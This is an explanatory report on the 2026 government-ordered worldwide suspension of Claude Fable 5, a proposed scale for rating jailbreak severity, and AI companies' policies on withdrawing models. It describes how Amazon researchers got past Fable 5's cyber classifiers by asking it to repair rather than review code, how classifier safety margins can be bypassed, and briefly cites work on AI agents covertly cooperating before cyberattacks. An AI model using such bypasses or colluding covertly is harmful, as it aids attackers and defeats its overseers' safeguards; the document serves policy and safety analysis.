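Users also have more alternatives than they did in 2023, which should make losing any one service less disruptive. Competition is strong enough that OpenAI cut the prices of its GPT-5.6 models in response to Chinese rivals, according to Pulcini. A student can switch to another chatbot in minutes, but a company that has built a product on one model may need weeks to test a replacement. The Italian studies provide little evidence about such companies because hardly any existed at the time.

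Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, throughout the 2023 suspension. The studies therefore measured only the loss of one chatbot. If a provider withdrew a model from every product that used it, people could lose their usual tool and their backup at the same time.

Providers could produce better estimates than outside economists. After an outage, a provider can see which customers stopped sending requests, how long they stayed away and whether they came back. It could ask a sample of them what they used instead and what work they lost. Publishing the results would give regulators more recent evidence than data from a few days of Italian coding in April 2023.

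## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest model, Claude Fable 5, from every user in the world because of an order from the US government, three days after releasing it. Italy's order had cut off only one country. US officials feared that people could get past the model's safeguards and use it to break into computers. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which this had led to harm, so the suspension was a precaution against possible misuse.

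### From release to return

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with stronger safeguards against hacking.

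| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly tells the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtains a licence. Anthropic withdraws both models for all users |
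| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison then ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., according to his blog post (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

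Users went without Fable 5 for between 18 and 19 days. Some websites say it returned on 18 June, but Anthropic's posts contradict this, and four members of Congress referred to the model's "continued unavailability" in a letter sent that day (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

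The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking connections by country, as OpenAI did in Italy, would have cut off an American on holiday in Paris and missed a French student in Boston, who would normally count as a foreign person. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of people it had never dealt with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such a rule can extend to a customer's foreign staff, and to software that sends their requests to the model automatically.

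Officials probably did not mind this result, because they had already asked for a full withdrawal. According to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. When Anthropic did not comply, the licence rule had the same effect.

### What Amazon's researchers showed

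Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her explanation that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work. An attacker could use the same answers to learn where a program is weak.

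Anthropic called the bypass minor. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it said Amazon's technique had unlocked only one of these borderline tasks. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, would be much more serious. Testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

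### The argument that other models can do the same

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If the bypass offered nothing more, the suspension would not have prevented misuse, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

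About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. They pointed out that defenders were already using other models, including open-source ones, to look for flaws.

Anthropic's test result is probably right, since other companies and the government could easily check it. But the flaws in Amazon's demonstration were minor and already known, and an easy test cannot show how much better one model is than another, because both may get full marks. Officials had reason to worry about what someone could find in harder code with the same technique, because Mythos 5 is unusually strong on such code.

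Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. One way to test this claim is to use the technique on programs with serious, hard-to-find flaws and compare Fable 5's results with Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's posts do not include such a comparison, and neither do the parts of the government's letters quoted in the press.

The open letter went further than Anthropic, saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Kahn also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises.

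Using this argument as a general rule also creates a problem. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, and all five models stay available. The government would need to apply one standard to all of them, which it didn't do in June. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That reasoning makes sense if the government was worried about Mythos's full abilities, but not if it was worried about the simple flaws in Amazon's report.

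### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's case is weaker, though CAISI may have reached this view only after the order.

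David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the start of the post, where Sacks says it is what he believes after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of his account is second-hand.

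Most of the other details come from anonymous sources. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. If so, Amazon's word would not be the only evidence, but confirming that a bypass works does not show that it gives attackers anything new. Axios' sources also said that at least five other companies had contacted officials about the model, but did not say what those companies had found.

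Some officials were worried about China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration suspected a South Korean telecommunications company, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's release. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked.

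One anonymous source also said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks about the Fable jailbreak.

These suspicions could explain why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon's report does not explain this, because the bypass got around Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5's approved users had little need for it when their version already had fewer safeguards. If officials feared that the wrong people had access to Mythos 5, they had a reason to restrict it, but cutting off only the suspect organisations would have been a narrower solution.

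Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the argument for stopping foreign access before settling the technical merits. That is sensible when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, but it justifies a pause of a few days much better than one of 18 days.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The government may have had secret evidence it could not share in full, but it still needed to tell Anthropic what to fix. Anthropic did already know about the bypass, because Amazon had reported it before Jassy spoke to officials.

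The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic was willing to work on the bypass but not to withdraw Fable 5 in the meantime.

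Anthropic also criticised the process, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent and fair procedure set out in law. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) replies that the government did roughly what Amodei had proposed in an essay that month. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, and Amazon was a third party.

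Amazon's report was not an official assessment. Besides an assessment, Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, but his denial would have been easier to believe if the order had come with written reasons.

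Finally, Anthropic warned that a precedent of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. That hasn't happened, since the government did not apply the standard to everyone. But the government's new approach did delay OpenAI by weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

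### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has often used such letters to stop companies selling chip technology to particular buyers in China, but never before to keep a product from every foreigner in the world.

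Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using the second provision against people from every country.

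A more basic problem is that export law may not cover remote use at all. Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. This suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

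The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak because the rules do not treat a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about poetry.

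Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who discussed the letter after it was published were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The R Street Institute, a think tank, adds that an executive order Trump had signed that month explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for advanced models.

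No court settled the question. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June and said that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. It is hard to see how a company could depend so heavily on a model that had been available for three days, especially when Opus 4.8 was still running. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the case after access returned. A government that ends each suspension within a few weeks may never have to defend one in court.

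The four members of Congress who wrote on 18 June, two from each party, asked Lutnick 12 questions. They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

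Kessler partly answered the last question in July, when he said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward. So in practice, a company that ignores the voluntary scheme risks losing its product.

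### The terms of return

Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. A list of approved organisations was much easier to apply than a nationality test. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the group contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

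For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

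The classifier also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders but too pessimistic about the fix. Anthropic did not publish the number of extra false positives, so the size of the increase is not publicly known. After Fable 5 returned, some users also complained that it would not answer basic biology questions. The new classifier probably did not cause this, because Fable 5 already had limits on biology when it launched.

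Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, so Anthropic and its customers cannot easily predict another suspension. Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a much clearer list in 2023.

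Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine major new models and their safeguards before release, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. These promises may do more for safety than the new classifier, which targets one technique. But they are only partly new, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

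### Did the suspension make anyone safer?

Anthropic could have trained the same classifier with Fable 5 still running. The suspension therefore gave extra protection only until the classifier was ready, which took at most 18 days. If *a* is the number of attackers per day who would have used the bypass, *r* is the share of them who could have done equally well with another model and *t* is the number of days until the fix, then the number of attackers the suspension hindered is about

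*a*(1 − *r*)*t*

For simple flaws like those in Amazon's report, *r* was close to 1, so the suspension hindered almost nobody. *r* may have been lower for difficult flaws, but nobody has published evidence of that. The government would have a much better case if the NSA found that the bypass gave Fable 5's users serious new abilities, or if a Chinese group was using Fable 5 to build its own model.

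The suspension probably caused most users little trouble. Fable 5 was three days old, and Willison's script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, which he used for a programming task the next day. Anthropic's remark that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people" therefore exaggerates the disruption. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest Claude model may have had more trouble.

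Mythos 5's users, who included organisations that run critical infrastructure, lost more. For two weeks they could not use the best available tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers could still use every other model. On the published evidence, withdrawing Mythos 5 probably made these organisations less safe. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also hurt the cyber capabilities of US allies.

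The suspension may have made Anthropic act faster. The company thought the bypass was minor, and without pressure it might have left the bypass unfixed to avoid more false positives. But the government could have applied that pressure by threatening export controls unless Anthropic blocked the technique within a week. Ninety minutes was far too short to train and test a new classifier.

During that week, Anthropic could have sent all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed programmers, and a determined attacker might have evaded it by disguising a request. But it would have made the reported bypass much harder to use, while other users kept Fable 5 and the approved defenders kept Mythos 5.

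## A proposed scale for how serious a safeguard failure is

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a way past Fable 5's safeguards was a minor problem or a threat to national security, and they had no shared scale for judging it. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks by how much they could help someone attack computer systems.

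### Why a successful jailbreak may be harmless

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort security-related requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can use the answer.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block requests until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
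| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates | Allow requests |

A classifier cannot always identify a request's category correctly, so Anthropic has it block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the safety margin, and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

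Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests usually score above 70. The company blocks everything above 40, so the safety margin runs from 40 to 70. Someone then finds a phrasing that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A request that scored 50 now scores 30 and gets through, but a harmful request that scored 85 now scores 65 and is still blocked. The jailbreak lets through only requests that the company had blocked out of caution. If the company had blocked only scores above 70, the harmful request would have got through too.

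Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes a little beyond it, but doesn't reach the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, including the one Amazon found.

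That judgement is less certain than it looks, because the line between low-risk and high-risk flaw-finding depends on how hard the flaw is to find. A user can give Fable 5 identically worded requests to check two programs, and get a trivial flaw in one and a very serious flaw in the other.

### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

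Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same job | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
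| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help an expert hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization depends partly on how much skill at prompting language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak might give expert hackers valuable help but be usable only by someone very skilled at prompting.

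The reviewers first score capability gain out of 4. If the score is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise they add up the four scores and use a table to convert the total into a level. The highest totals are rated CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Reviewers can raise this level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software; the company cannot fix the problem soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known one.

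Adding the scores may seem odd for a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last. But if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor *k*, then

*k*^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability) = *k*^gain × *k*^breadth × *k*^ease × *k*^discoverability

so adding points amounts to multiplying dangers. This is reasonable, since a technique that is both twice as useful and available to twice as many attackers could do about four times the harm. It also explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the danger it adds is zero whatever the other scores are, and a sum would hide that.

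Still, the same total can describe very different problems. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes, while another scores 1 on all four, for the same total of 4. The first could help an expert find one devastating flaw, while the second gives slight help with a few minor ones. Reviewers can raise the first jailbreak's level, but they aren't required to.

### One flaw, three ratings

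Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a very widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. In three hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

Two of the cases are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and it receives a more serious rating. The third case is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

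The model does the same thing in all three cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. A rating therefore needs a date, and a company should review old ratings when better tools come out.

A rating of zero means only that blocking this jailbreak would not take anything away from attackers. The flaw itself can still be dangerous. Attackers kept using Log4Shell after it became public, because many organisations were slow to fix it.

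By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would score at or near zero for capability gain if it exposed only flaws that weaker models could find. It would score high if, as US officials feared, it gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5. Using the scale, the two sides would have seen that most of their dispute was about capability gain, though not which of them was right.

### Can a company rate its own product?

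Anthropic loses money if a high rating leads it to restrict a model, so it has a reason to score jailbreaks low. The rule against lowering a level does not prevent this, because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes. Capability gain is the easiest axis to get wrong, since a zero there ends the process.

Outside researchers already complain about how companies handle their reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many developers. The companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone how long a fix will take and do not promise to act. Unknown researchers will probably have more trouble, because they lack FAR.AI's connections.

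A published scale helps a little, because a researcher who disagrees with a rating can say which of the four scores is wrong and why. That is harder for a company to dismiss than a general complaint. Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, but Anthropic still reviews those reports itself.

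An outside body could do the scoring instead. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a centre that would pass standard reports of AI flaws to everyone affected. They point out that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Such a centre would be well placed to rate jailbreaks, because it would see reports about many companies' models and would not sell any of them. It would need funding and access to the models.

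For now, the company could at least ask two outsiders to score any jailbreak it wants to rate CJS-0 or CJS-1, and publish all the scores. This check matters most for low ratings, because nobody is likely to look at those jailbreaks again.

### When every model becomes more dangerous

Log4Shell's rating fell because security scanners improved, which was good for defenders. A rating can also fall because a rival releases a dangerous model. If that model already helps attackers with a task, a Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocks the same help scores low for capability gain, even though attackers are better off than they were a year earlier.

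Suppose four companies release models one after another. Each model, once jailbroken, lets attackers do a little more than the previous one did, enough to score 1 for capability gain. After the fourth release, attackers can do much more than they could before the first, but no jailbreak has scored above 1.

The weakest safeguards in the industry make this worse. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts to bypass their safeguards, but getting past those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If reviewers count a jailbroken rival model as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings for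 failures at more careful companies.

Anthropic's approach is still right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Engineers have limited time, and blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere for $300 achieves little. Defenders also benefit when companies allow flaw-finding that is already widely available. But the approach is a bad way to judge whether the whole industry is becoming more dangerous. For that, reviewers could give each jailbreak a second score for capability gain, measured against the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. In the example above, the second score would rise with each release while the ordinary score stayed at 1.

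### Why experts may disagree

Even independent reviewers will not always give the same score. They may disagree about whether an answer would speed up an expert, or how much skill a prompt required. If one reviewer scores a jailbreak one point higher than another on every axis, their totals differ by four, as much as the difference between no capability gain and the maximum. The worked examples help reviewers interpret the scores consistently. To find out how often reviewers agree, Anthropic would need to have several people rate the same jailbreaks separately, and it has not published such a test.

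Software security has had a similar scale for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed CJS scale with three systems for ranking software flaws. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and SSVC uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide, for example, whether to repair it at once or wait. Security teams use EPSS and SSVC because they cannot decide what to do first from a severity score alone. The CJS scale is closest to CVSS, so it probably needs similar additions.

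A different choice of factors can also reverse a ranking. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scoring method, the score runs from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Each of the four quantities runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak with a flexibility of 0.5 and a danger of 1 scores about 5.0 if it works on one model out of 12, from one company out of six, and 8.5 if it works on all 12 models. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that works on more models could score lower, because jailbreaking Fable 5 gives attackers less that is new if they can get the same output from other companies' models.

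Neither answer is a mistake, because 0DIN's score reflects how many products need repair, while Anthropic's reflects how much one product adds to an attacker's options. But a company and a government using different scales could reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak, which is the problem Anthropic wanted to solve.

### Harm the scale leaves out

The four axes describe what a jailbreak could do, regardless of how it has been used. A technique that a researcher demonstrated once in a lab gets the same scores as an identical one that criminals have used against 200 companies, unless the criminals have also made it easier to find or use. Actual use matters a lot when deciding whether to suspend a service, because if criminals are already using the technique, people are being hurt while the company waits.

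Anthropic's description of the worst jailbreaks includes actual harm: its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. None of the scale's axes measures actual harm, so reviewers would have to account for it by raising the level.

The scale also covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons, sexual images or scams that involve no hacking. Anthropic handles fraud with safeguards other than its cyber misuse classifiers, and it does not claim that its scale fits every kind of misuse.

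The Grok case shows why nobody should stretch the scale to fit misuse it wasn't designed for. Deepfake websites could already undress women in photographs before Grok did, so on a literal reading Grok added no capability and its images would rate CJS-0. Scoring would stop there, before anyone considered ease of use. But Grok made such images far faster than those sites did, and the harm came from how many people used the feature and how easily they could use it. Most of them didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok produced the images when asked.

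A scale for misuse involving sexual images would have to start from the number of victims, how badly the images hurt them and whether anyone could undo the harm. A narrow scale for hacking is still worth having, because questions about expert attackers make little sense for sexual images, and a single scale for both would probably be too vague to use.

### What each level requires

No level requires a company to suspend a model. Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how to respond, but has described a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreaks. Once it confirms such a jailbreak's severity, it will immediately start putting "preliminary mitigations" in place. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

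"Preliminary mitigations" could mean a rough filter, a limit on certain customers or taking the model offline. Anthropic has not said which it means or how quickly it must finish them. Anthropic and its partners plan to cover how developers should respond to jailbreaks as well as how to rate them. Until they do, any duty to suspend a service has to come from a company's own policy or from the law.

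Automatic suspension at CJS-4 could be the wrong response, although it would be simple and hard to evade. If a company can block a critical jailbreak within an hour, withdrawing the model from everyone would achieve very little. A CJS-3 jailbreak that attackers are already using, and that will take a month to fix, could be a much better reason to suspend. Reviewers can raise a rating when no quick fix exists, but the final level does not show whether they raised it for that reason. Companies should therefore publish the expected repair time and any known attacks beside the level.

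### Adoption since July

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style rating system that grades a jailbreak by its capability gain, its scope and how easily people can deploy it, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. These factors closely match three of the four axes in the July draft from Anthropic and its partners, so the proposal probably developed from that draft.

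The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its involvement makes it harder for one company to change the rules to suit itself, but does not make the rules independent of the companies, which may all prefer lenient ratings. The same is true of another body that could manage the scale. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

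No government appears to have publicly adopted either version. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it. Secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but it also means a company cannot tell in advance which findings will alarm officials, which was one of Anthropic's complaints in June.

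A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and check those levels against real incidents. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and each would require companies to have certain safeguards in place. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

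This goes further than the CJS scale in the most important respect, because a rating would oblige the company to act. It would probably be slower to use, though. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, while a company that learns of a jailbreak may have to rate it the same day. To combine the two, the government could set the levels and the required responses, and companies could give each new jailbreak a provisional rating that an examiner could overrule.

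## What company policies and laws say about withdrawing a service

A high severity rating leads to a suspension only if a rule requires the company to act on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy on severe risks from their models, but these policies cover when to release a model in much more detail than when to withdraw one. Authorities in the European Union and China can order a company to withdraw or suspend an AI service. US state laws on advanced AI mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents.

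### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. It has no threshold for users who carry out cyberattacks, so it probably would not have applied to the 2025 espionage campaign or the bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic's usage policy covers less extreme misuse.

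Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. This check is useful because Anthropic made that kind of argument about Fable 5 in June.

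No finding in these reports requires Anthropic to withdraw a model. The company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It updated the policy on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, and none of the five changes it listed was about withdrawing a released model.

The policy used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic would also withdraw a released model if it turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had and temporary measures were not enough. It would offer a less capable model until the safeguards were ready.

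Anthropic (2026) replaced these commitments with version 3.0 on 24 February. Its main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

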